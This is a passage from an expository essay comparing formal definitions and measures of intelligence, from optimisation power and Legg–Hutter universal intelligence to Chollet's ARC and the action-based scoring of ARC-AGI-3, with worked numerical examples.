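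Evolution doesn't always optimise. One version of a gene may displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. Such a cycle has no consistent preference ordering, and Yudkowsky doesn't count it as optimisation.

Natural selection also works differently from an engineer. The essay *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* distinguishes behaviour guided towards an outcome by predictions from behaviour that has survived because it led to the outcome. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection, without having to foresee the drug, whereas an engineer who designs a new antibiotic relies largely on prediction. Both have the same optimisation power if they hit equally small targets, because the measure doesn't depend on how they reached them.

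For the same reason, a lookup table that contained an expert's reply to every question would score exactly the same as the expert. Whoever filled in the table may deserve the credit, but we can't tell this from the outcomes.

### Why optimisation is not enough

Yudkowsky didn't think that optimisation alone amounts to intelligence. *Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and each adjective excludes some systems that would qualify on their optimisation score alone.

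The word "efficient" excludes brute force. A program that tries every possible answer will find the best one if it has unlimited time, and will then earn the highest possible score. In the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong argued that the measure already deals with exhaustive search, because a machine that has a year to produce something and spends it searching without result scores zero. A reader objected that the same program then gets one score for ten minutes and another for ten years, so the score measures the program, computer and deadline together. Armstrong agreed that it applies to the whole system and not to the algorithm alone. But people who call one search method more intelligent than another usually mean the algorithm.

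Natural selection is also inefficient. It has produced organisms that humans cannot yet build, such as butterflies, but it has used the resources of a whole planet over billions of years. Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards for that reason, and he proposes measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used.

"Cross-domain" excludes systems that can do only one thing. A chess program hits a very small target among all possible games but can't plan a journey. A single score doesn't show this limit, or even how hard the one task was. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. For some examples of each, a random answer is equally likely to be right. A calculator that does the subtraction then scores as many bits as a machine that solves the formula, even though nobody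 knows a generally fast method for solving such formulas. Testing a system on many different problems would reveal the gap, and definitions that average performance over environments use this approach.

The adjectives "efficient" and "cross-domain" sort the other cases fairly well. Yudkowsky regarded natural selection as cross-domain, since it has solved problems in flight, chemistry and vision, but it is extremely inefficient. Deep Blue was fast at chess but useless elsewhere. The ball in the bowl uses hardly any resources but reaches only one target. The foolish king does worse once his army and treasury count as resources used, though how much worse depends on how one weighs an army against thinking.

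Dividing by resources also bears on whether a more complex machine is more intelligent. If two machines do equally well at the same tasks, the one with less memory and a slower processor is the more intelligent by this measure. Yudkowsky had heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, its processing power and the amount of data from its sensors. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that managers who count lines of code should regard them as lines spent, not lines produced.

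## Intelligence as success across many environments

A chess program can have great optimisation power in chess and none anywhere else. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They arrived at this definition by looking for what ten earlier ones, mostly by psychologists, had in common. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, wrote of "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". W. F. Dearborn wrote of the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and David Wechsler wrote of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment.

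Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. The individual interacts with something outside itself, such as a problem or a situation. It can do better or worse, which implies a goal. It also has to learn and adapt, which implies that it doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance. Their definition combines these features but omits reasoning, planning and memory, because they regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities. A machine might produce the same effect with abilities that people lack.

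### Actions, observations and rewards

The exact definition uses an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. An agent is any rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far, and an environment is a similar rule for observations and rewards.

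The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns it, so the same scheme covers both winning at chess and finding food. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a tester can't explain a goal in words to a dog or a simple program, which is the same reason animal trainers use treats.

In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

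An agent's score in one environment is its expected total reward. Legg and Hutter consider only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, however long the interaction lasts. The usual alternative is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but this limits how far ahead an agent needs to look. With a 5% discount per step, rewards more than about twenty steps away hardly matter, and some tasks require planning further ahead.

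The "wide range" consists of every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. This includes games of chance, since a program can state the odds of a coin toss without predicting the toss. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally. Each one gets a weight of 2^(−K(*μ*)), where K(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment *μ*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Every extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is then

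Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*),

where V(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in *μ*, and the sum runs over all computable environments.

The weights are meant to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests also reward this. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, and 58 for the fifth. So 58 also fits the sequence, but people still count 10 as the intelligent answer.

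Sometimes the simplest hypothesis leads to disaster. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player says "yes". In the thirteenth round, he shoots anyone who says "yes". A clever player will have noticed the pattern, say "yes" and die, while a dim one may survive by luck. The weights don't exclude such games, but this one counts for less than the same game without the shooting, because its program has to specify the exception and is therefore longer.

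### A toy version with three environments

Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, an agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from the one it pressed last. The second is the coin game with biased coins, and the third is chess. One agent is a perfect chess program that can do nothing else, and the other is a simple learner that remembers its last few moves and the rewards they earned. The complexities and rewards are invented, and real programs would be much longer.

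| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Biased coins | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1 | 0.1 |

The chess program scores 1/64, or about 0.016. The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.1/64, or about 0.327, roughly twenty times as much. If the learner lost every game of chess, its score would barely fall. It could match the chess program with a reward of 0.0625 in the button game alone.

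Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. They then improve the learner in steps. The basic version can't learn to alternate between two buttons because it ignores its own last action, but a version that looks two steps back can. Even this version will mostly rest at the bottom of a playground slide if resting earns a little, climbing earns nothing and sliding down on the next turn earns far more. A version that plans two steps ahead will climb so that it can slide down.

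AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so none can compute AIXI or the exact score of any agent.

### Where complexity enters the formula

The K in the formula is the complexity of the environment, not the agent. The agent affects the score only through the rewards it collects, so a three-line program and a brain with billions of neurons get the same score if they earn the same rewards. So on this definition, complexity is not sufficient for intelligence. An agent that follows a long list of random actions is complex but will usually do badly, because it exploits no regularity in its environment. A crystal, treated as an agent that always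 takes the same action, gets only the rewards that happen to follow from that action. Natural selection is harder to score, because someone would first have to decide what counts as its actions and rewards.

A lookup table can score very well on Legg and Hutter's measure. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an agent can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period, provided later rewards count for little. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, and their formula doesn't include the computation either would need.

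An environment's complexity is also different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment, with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations, that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent can succeed in it by doing nothing. They suggest that a problem is difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. By that standard, a huge maze is easy if you can get out by keeping one hand on the wall.

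They still weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the environment works, which may include much that is irrelevant to earning rewards. A high score therefore doesn't require solving hard problems. Bill Hibbard, an early critic, pointed out that lucky choices in the first steps of a simple environment can add more to the score than good choices in a very difficult one.

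### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on the programming language or, in theoretical work, on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but a ten-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) showed how to exploit this. It modifies an ordinary reference machine so that the program "1" produces chess and every program from the old machine must be preceded by ten 0s. No other programs run. The new machine can still compute everything the old one could, but chess now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2, while all other environments together have a weight below 0.001. In the toy example, the button game and the coin game now take 12 and 13 bits. The chess-playing program scores 0.5 and the learner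 about 0.05, so their ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

The same construction works for any environment, including one that rewards a useless habit. Hutter, who had helped to invent the measure, went further with Leike. They found which action AIXI takes first, then constructed an environment that gives no reward forever after that action and the maximum reward forever after any other. They chose a machine that gives this environment almost all the weight, so AIXI scores close to 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

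Leike and Hutter also proved that, for any computable way of behaving, some machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the highest available. For an agent that does nothing, the proof gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent does something else, and then never gives it any reward again. Leike and Hutter call these weights a "dogmatic prior", because an agent that used them as its beliefs would expect punishment for leaving the routine, and would keep to it unless it expected almost no reward from doing so. Such an agent might never discover that the punishment wasn't real. An AIXI with these beliefs can score close to the minimum when an ordinary machine supplies the weights for the test. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

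Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking. They argued that the effect should be small for highly capable agents if the machines are simple, and that the ranking of their simple learners didn't depend much on the choice of natural machine. Other defenders add that agents could practise on sample environments before the test. Practice would probably help AIXI with the fatal first action, since AIXI would meet that environment in the samples, but it may not help an agent whose beliefs stop it from trying anything new.

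The appeal to simple or natural machines is reasonable but hard to make exact. One could require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard. The requirement also wouldn't exclude much. If the dogmatic machine is set so that the agent abandons its routine only when expected rewards fall below 1/1,000, ten extra bits are enough to run any ordinary program on it. Leike and Hutter also describe an attempt to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, which failed because the average it was meant to find doesn't exist.

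Hibbard's remedy was to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations and to set a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops a few tiny programs from dominating the score, and the numerical operations make the environments more like the physical world. These changes make the measure less universal, because someone has to decide which environments resemble the physical world.

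### Whether simple environments should count for more

Even with an agreed machine, it is not obvious that simpler environments should count for more. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging decisions across many environments but reject giving simpler ones more weight. They are economists who study decisions with missing data, where people often treat a convenient assumption as knowledge. They find "simplicity" too vague to guide decisions, and they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. Simple and complex things coexist in nature. They also cite Sterkenburg (2025), who defends Occam's razor in machine learning without assuming that the truth is simple.

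The charge of vagueness is weak against the formula, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a machine. The objection about likelihood is stronger. Legg and Hutter describe the weights as prior probabilities of environments, but they also say the weights are meant to reward agents for using Occam's razor. If the weights are probabilities, using them requires evidence that simpler environments are more likely. No such evidence is needed if they are only a rule for scoring a test, but then a high score doesn't guarantee success in the real world.

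Hibbard had raised a related objection. Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, when someone is explaining what they have seen. In the formula, however, programs serve as questions, and longer programs tend to be harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. He also saw that one can't simply reverse the weights, because with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights have to approach zero as programs get longer. This partly answers Dominitz and Manski, although it doesn't determine how fast the weights should fall or which of the shorter programs should get the most.

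Weighting environments equally doesn't help, even if there are finitely many. Hibbard proved that every agent then gets the same average score across all environments that have a given number of internal states and never return to the same state. For each environment in which an action brings a high reward, there is another that is identical up to that point but gives a low reward, so past experience doesn't help an agent choose its next action. Critics have used similar "no free lunch" theorems to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that these theorems don't apply to their measure because it doesn't weight environments equally.

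Dominitz and Manski prefer decision theory. A decision maker lists the possible states of the world and rejects any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Several actions usually remain, and there are reasonable ways to choose among them but no single best one. One could compare agents the same way, without weights, by ranking one above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens when all computable environments are included. Whenever one agent does better than another in some environment, a different environment rewards the second agent and punishes the first. Any ranking of agents across all computable environments therefore depends entirely on the weights.

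### Tests that grade items by complexity

José Hernández-Orallo, a Spanish computer scientist, had begun building tests on similar principles in the late 1990s. His C-test consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, but each has a calculated complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with "m", while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12 and continues with "g". The second is harder because it alternates between two sequences, one moving forwards two letters at a time and the other moving back one letter at a time, wrapping from "a" to "z". The calculation uses a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time, which makes it computable, but finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program still took more than two trillion program runs.

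Each item has one continuation that is much simpler than the others, so the right answer is less likely to change with the reference machine. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave intuitively reasonable results with people. Their main criticism is that the test is passive, since the person taking it only watches a sequence and predicts, without having to explore or act.

A more serious problem is that someone can write a program specifically to answer the test questions. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) described one of about 960 lines in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. It used keywords to identify the type of question, then applied a rule for that type. For number sequences, it checked a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a fixed amount. It averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests, compared with a human average of about 100. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, and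 it did worst on tests that relied on language and general knowledge.

Sanghi and Dowe gave the program a good deal of help. They first reformatted most of the questions, and they gave it the average score for guessing on questions they couldn't present to it, such as those with pictures. According to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), the program also came with a list of 25,143 words. Sanghi and Dowe hadn't yet programmed it to handle matrices, directions or comparisons. The result therefore shows that a score on a familiar kind of question may reflect preparation for that kind of question, not that 960 lines are enough for average human intelligence. Calculating the complexity of each item doesn't remove this problem, because a programmer can still write rules for the patterns in the items.

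Interactive tests should be harder to prepare for. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues used a simplified version of a test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) to compare 20 people from a university department with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards which action is best in each situation. The player moved among three to nine cells while two characters, Good and Evil, repeated a fixed sequence of moves and left positive and negative rewards behind. The player had to work out which character was which and where they would go next. Each test had seven exercises of 20 to 80 steps. Random play would average zero on a scale from −1 to 1.

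The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, not a statistically significant difference. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the sequence of moves Good and Evil followed. Rewards were lower on more complex sequences, with a correlation of −0.257 for people and −0.444 for Q-learning. Estimated complexity accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's rewards and 20% in Q-learning's. The number of cells made no significant difference.

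Grading by complexity had some success in identifying which exercises were harder, but the overall scores did not separate people from Q-learning, a program that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't consider very intelligent. They concluded that their test was probably not general enough. They had also tuned Q-learning for this kind of exercise by trying 400 combinations of settings, and the exercises may have been too short or too easy to reveal a difference. But the problem might also lie in the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter had wondered in 2007 whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. If people did no better than Q-learning on the full measure, the measure would fail Carnap's test of similarity to the everyday concept.

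Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suspected that the random patterns in that experiment suited algorithms better than people. Their own test stays closer to the formula. They generated environments by randomly choosing programs in a minimal language with eight basic instructions, plus one they added for random numbers. Each extra bit in a program halves its chance of being chosen, so the sampling favours simple environments without anyone having to calculate their complexity. They discarded programs that ran for too long, and ran each remaining program both with its rewards as given and with them reversed, so that random play would score zero.

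Legg and Veness tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as they expected. An agent that ignored its observations did better than random play, three versions of Q-learning did better still, and an approximation of AIXI did best. The approximation learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials. Changing details of the language, such as the number of symbols, made little difference. This is some evidence that a natural machine gives sensible rankings, but Legg and Veness tried only one basic language and judged the rankings by their own expectations of the algorithms.

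Legg and Veness also examined the programs that defined the environments. Programs of fewer than five symbols produced nothing very interesting, while many of those with about thirty seemed incomprehensible to them. Almost 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer. That share fell to 20% when the software concentrated on the programs that most improved the precision of an agent's score, and most of the extra sampling went to programs of 20 to 40 symbols.

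## Intelligence as efficiency

A program that guesses at random will eventually reach any goal that is possible and that it can recognise. Hitting a target that one outcome in a million satisfies counts as about 20 bits of optimisation power, and random guessing takes about a million tries to do it. Each further bit doubles the number of tries. A computer that makes a million tries a second reaches 20 bits in about a second, 30 bits in 18 minutes, 40 bits in 13 days and 50 bits in 36 years. It would need about 38 billion years to reach 80 bits, almost three times the age of the universe.

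The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) points out that brute force is the easiest algorithm to discover, understand and write. It also gives exact answers to the hardest standard problems in computing, for which practical methods often give only approximations. However, brute force is wasteful, and Yampolskiy extends the idea to other kinds of waste, such as storing a string symbol by symbol when a shorter description would do.

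If waste separates blind search from intelligence, a definition of intelligence has to mention resources somehow, and several do. Yudkowsky's essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes two from Shane Legg's collection of 71 definitions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, in achieving goals. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined it as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space.

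### Optimisation divided by resources

Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Blind search scores badly on this measure, and its score falls as problems get harder, because it needs about a million tries to achieve 20 bits of optimisation, a billion for 30 bits and a trillion for 40. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on the risks of AI, adopted the ratio in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They argued that if two agents are equally able to get what they want, the one that needs far less time and computing power seems to be acting more intelligently.

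Natural selection also ranks low. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky lists things that human designers can do and selection can't: shape a part to fit another that they will design later, change several interdependent parts at once, learn from a single test, and decide which changes are worth trying. He guesses that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce things far superior to anything in biology. Nobody can test that guess, but the comparison is the right kind because both sides have the same resources.

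*Optimization* mentions an alternative to division, which is to ask how much earlier thinking it took to create a system that gets the same result with equal or fewer resources. This brings in the designers' work, and it is not obvious how to count it. *Measuring Optimization Power* observes that Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, but the machine has to search afresh in every game. Deep Blue is extremely inefficient if all the engineering work is counted against one game, but spread over a million games, that work adds almost nothing to each. A lookup table is the extreme case, because finding a row takes very little computation and nearly all the work goes into filling in the table.

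Even the amount of resources a search uses depends on whether one counts trials, machines or time. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that its score leaves out both the number of trials and how many of them have to happen one after another. A million computers that make one guess each can finish almost at once, while a single computer takes a million times as long to make the same guesses.

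### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by "resources" makes little sense. The word covers time, memory, energy, data and labour, and there is no obvious way to add these up. Suppose program A solves a problem in 10 seconds with 1 gigabyte of memory, and program B solves it in 5 seconds with 4 gigabytes. If a gigabyte counts as much as one second, A uses the equivalent of 11 seconds and B uses 9, so B is more efficient. If a gigabyte counts as much as five seconds, A uses 15 and B uses 25, so A is more efficient.

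Hanson instead wanted a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input separately. For a farm, the function would give the harvest for every combination of land, labour and fertiliser, so it would show how much the harvest grows when the farmer adds a little fertiliser and changes nothing else. For a mind, it would give performance on a particular task for every combination of time, memory and other inputs.

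Yudkowsky conceded most of this. He called his division "very naive" and gave a counterexample in which one mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he suspected that the second mind was much better designed. Blind search supports his suspicion, because it needs about a trillion times as many tries for 80 bits as for 40, while the second mind needed only twice as many operations as the first.

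The problem in this example arises because bits are logarithms and operations are not. Subtracting the logarithm of the operations from the optimisation power gives the number of bits a system gains over blind guessing with the same number of operations. If each guess takes one operation, a trillion operations yield almost 40 bits by guessing alone. The first mind has then gained about 0.1 bits and the second about 39, while blind search scores roughly zero on every problem. Subtracting works better than dividing, but it still needs a single figure for resources, so it doesn't answer Hanson.

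Yudkowsky also had doubts about production functions. Economists can compare unlike inputs and outputs because markets put prices on them. But many products of thought are one of a kind, and a second copy of a file is worth almost nothing to someone who has the first. Market prices also depend on the judgement of hedge funds and other traders. If those traders are stupid, the prices will be unreliable, so prices can't help measure how intelligent an entire economy is.

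The system's own valuations of its resources are no more reliable. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a well-organised AI would balance its resources so that it could gain nothing by moving a little computing power from one task to another. But if a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing power, memory may really be twice as useful, or the mind may be bad at using its processor. An observer can't tell which without already knowing how clever the mind is.

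Yudkowsky was left with a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Programs A and B stay unranked, because A uses less memory and B uses less time. He had wanted more than a partial ordering, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how to weigh memory against time.

### A cheap system against a strong one

Division can also reward a system for attempting very little, even when there is only one resource. Suppose a program on a phone achieves 20 bits with one joule of energy, and a program in a data centre achieves 60 bits with a million joules. The phone program scores 20 bits per joule and the data centre program scores 0.00006. The phone program's score is more than 300,000 times higher, although the data centre program can hit targets a trillion times smaller.

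Defining intelligence as the ratio of results to effort does not match how people use the word "intelligent". A child who answers easy questions instantly may have a better ratio than a mathematician who takes a year to prove a difficult theorem, but the child is not more intelligent.

The two programs are easier to compare when they have the same amount of energy to use. In this invented example, each column is a production function with energy as its only input.

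| Energy budget | Phone program | Data-centre program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 joule | 20 bits | 0 bits |
| 1,000 joules | 24 bits | 30 bits |
| 1 million joules | 26 bits | 60 bits |

The phone program is better on one joule and worse on the larger budgets, so no single ranking is correct for every budget. Ranking two systems is easy only when one is ahead at every budget. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* suggested that the ability to use extra resources should itself be a dimension of intelligence, and wondered whether a human mind with ten times the memory would work better or be overwhelmed.

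In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell distinguish a system's capabilities from its intelligence. Large systems can gain new capabilities as they grow, which complexity scientists sum up as "more is different". The paper describes intelligence as "less is more", meaning the ability to solve problems ever faster and with fewer resources. On this view, a language model could gain abilities from more parts and more data without becoming more intelligent.

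This is a useful warning against treating size as a sign of intelligence. It is less convincing for a problem that only an energy-intensive system can solve, because there is no lower-energy solution to show whether using, say, a million joules is wasteful or close to the minimum possible.

### Scarcity as a condition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. This definition doesn't express efficiency as a ratio. The system has limited processing power, new tasks can arrive at any time and need a prompt answer, and it may face questions that its experience hasn't prepared it for. It can't check every possibility under those conditions, so it has to decide what to attend to.

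Blind search with unlimited time fails this definition because it never faces a shortage. AIXI ranks highest on Legg and Hutter's scale, but it also fails because it needs unlimited computation. A simple device that uses few resources doesn't qualify on that basis alone, since it must also adapt. The definition identifies the kind of situation that calls for intelligence, but it supplies no number for ranking two systems that both adapt under shortage, so comparing them requires another measure.

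Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, does supply a numerical measure in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). It resembles Legg and Hutter's but gives more weight to the goals and environments that are likely to matter to the agent in practice. He then defines an "efficient" version, which divides what the agent achieves by the computation it uses. This version has the same problem as Yudkowsky's ratio, because a modest achievement that takes very little computation can score higher than a great one that takes much more. Goertzel at least keeps both measures, so a reader can see an agent's total achievement as well as its achievement per unit of computation.

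### Chollet's ratio

Chollet (2019) gives the best-known account of intelligence as efficiency, in which the scarce resource is information. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because experimenters can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. People have to learn chess, so a person's skill at it is good evidence of a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers.

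Chollet uses this argument against the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds. He thinks the complaint confuses an intelligent process with its product. The chess program is the product, and the intelligence was in the researchers who created it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, defined the field in 1968 as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence in a person. Chollet is closer to John McCarthy, another founder, whose aim, as later paraphrased, was for machines to do tasks they had never seen and had not been prepared for.

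For a single task, the core of Chollet's measure is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Each term is a fraction of the information in a solution to the task. The solution is the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill, and its length is its Kolmogorov complexity.

- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that one could not get from the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if what worked in training works everywhere.
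- Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system contains before training starts.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system takes in during training, also as a fraction of the solution. Information counts only if the system doesn't have it at the time, so a system that forgets a lesson pays for it again.

Suppose the solution is 100 bits long and the best training-time program supplies 40 of them, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. One learner starts with the other 60 bits and takes in the 40 from training once, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.6. A second learner starts with the same 60 bits but keeps forgetting, and takes in the 40 bits six times before it reaches the same skill. It scores 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 2.4), or 0.2, which makes it a third as efficient as the first.

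The full measure averages these ratios over different courses of training and a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to tasks and skill levels that matter more. A system that learns one thing efficiently and nothing else therefore scores low if the range is wide.

Because priors and experience are both amounts of information, they are easier to add than seconds and gigabytes. But Chollet avoids Hanson's objection partly by leaving computation, time, energy and risk out of the ratio and discussing efficiency in those separately. A machine that needed a huge amount of energy to learn from three examples could still do very well on his measure and very badly on Goertzel's.

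Nobody can calculate Chollet's ratio exactly, since it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. He therefore proposed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only the kind of knowledge that people are born with, such as a sense of objects and shapes. ARC is designed to keep priors and experience small and similar for everyone, rather than to measure them. Limiting them is difficult when developers can train a model on many practice puzzles.

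### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, has published the cost per task next to scores on the grid puzzles. A price in dollars combines computing time, memory and energy in one figure, but it has the weakness Yudkowsky saw in market prices. If a company halves what it charges for a model, the cost per task halves even though the model hasn't changed.

The latest version of the test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counts actions instead. It consists of small video games on a 64 by 64 grid. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the aim. According to *Schema* (2026), which tests a method for learning such rules, there are 25 public games with 183 levels, plus 55 semi-private games for official evaluations and 55 private ones for a competition. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder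 puzzles.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, calls efficiency "a fundamental aspect in the measurement of intelligence". The foundation expected the action count to allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had come close in 2011, when they compared the rewards that people and Q-learning earned in a fixed number of steps.

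*VISTA* (2026), which describes software for playing these games, sets out the scoring formula. If *h* is a typical number of actions for people who completed a level on their first attempt at the game, and *a* is the number the AI took, then

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%.

If a typical person finishes a level in 20 actions, an AI that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. An AI that takes 18 or fewer gets the maximum score, and one that doesn't finish the level scores zero.

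Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An AI that completes only the first three at the human pace scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as people do on those levels, it scores 10%. It can't get more than 40% however fast it is, because the levels it completes cap its game score. Runs with equal scores can therefore differ in efficiency, so *VISTA* also reports the total number of actions.

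Every action counts towards the total, whether the player is exploring the game or carrying out a plan. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), another paper on the games, points out that squaring the ratio heavily penalises unguided exploration. An AI that takes 20 actions to find out how a level works and 20 more to complete it loses three-quarters of the score if people needed only 20 for both.

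The count of actions is fairly close to Chollet's "experience", since each action gives the player an observation to learn from. But a player who has understood a level still needs actions to finish it, and may learn nothing new from them. The count also leaves out what a player learned before the test. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage of this earlier learning by keeping most of the games unpublished.

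The test counts a system's actions but not the computation between them, so two systems that take the same number of actions on the same levels get the same score, even if one used a thousand times as much computation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* compares systems under two sets of rules. Systems in the competition play hidden games offline with one graphics processor and at most nine hours, while large commercial models play the public games on their companies' servers with no time limit. Measuring efficiency by the number of actions makes sense for a robot that might break something, but it is a poor guide to how much energy or money a system uses.

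### Where the system ends

An efficiency score also depends on what counts as part of the system and what counts as one of its resources. A language model plays these games through a harness, which is software that presents the game, records what has happened and passes on the model's actions. To use invented figures, a model might score 60% on ARC-AGI-3 with a plain harness that works the same way for every model, and 90% with one that its developer built to manage what the model keeps in view.

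If the system is the model alone, the harness is an aid, like a notebook for a person. It is then fair to give every model the same harness, and 60% is the relevant figure. If the system is everything the developer supplies, it includes the better harness, and 90% measures what the combination can do. But the developer's engineers built that harness beforehand, so under Chollet's ratio any information it supplied about how to play would count as priors.

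Comparing the model with people doesn't settle where to draw the line between the model and its harness. People bring their own memory to the games, and they would probably play badly if they forgot what had happened a few moves earlier. So a model with poor means of keeping track of the game may lack something the human players have. But people's memory evolved for general use, while engineers can adapt a harness to a particular kind of test. The more the harness's features help with unrelated tasks, the more of the difference between the two scores reflects general ability.

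### Intelligence per unit of energy

Measuring efficiency by energy use doesn't avoid these arguments, because calculating the ratio of intelligence to energy still requires a number for the intelligence. Energy itself is easy to compare, since every physical system uses it and everyone measures it in the same units. The human brain, for example, runs on about 20 watts, far less than the computers behind the most capable AI models.

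*Intelligence per Watt*, a 2025 paper on running language models on personal computers, divides the share of test questions a model answers correctly by the power the computer draws. This ratio is useful for choosing between a laptop and a distant data centre, but it depends on which questions are asked. An easy test favours small models because they answer nearly every question correctly and use little power.

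Accuracy also has an upper limit, so accuracy per watt exaggerates the advantage of low-power models near the top of the scale. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly at 100 watts and another answers 99% correctly at 200 watts. The first gets 0.9 percentage points per watt and the second about 0.5, although the second makes only a tenth as many mistakes. A doctor or an engineer may consider that reduction in mistakes well worth the extra power.

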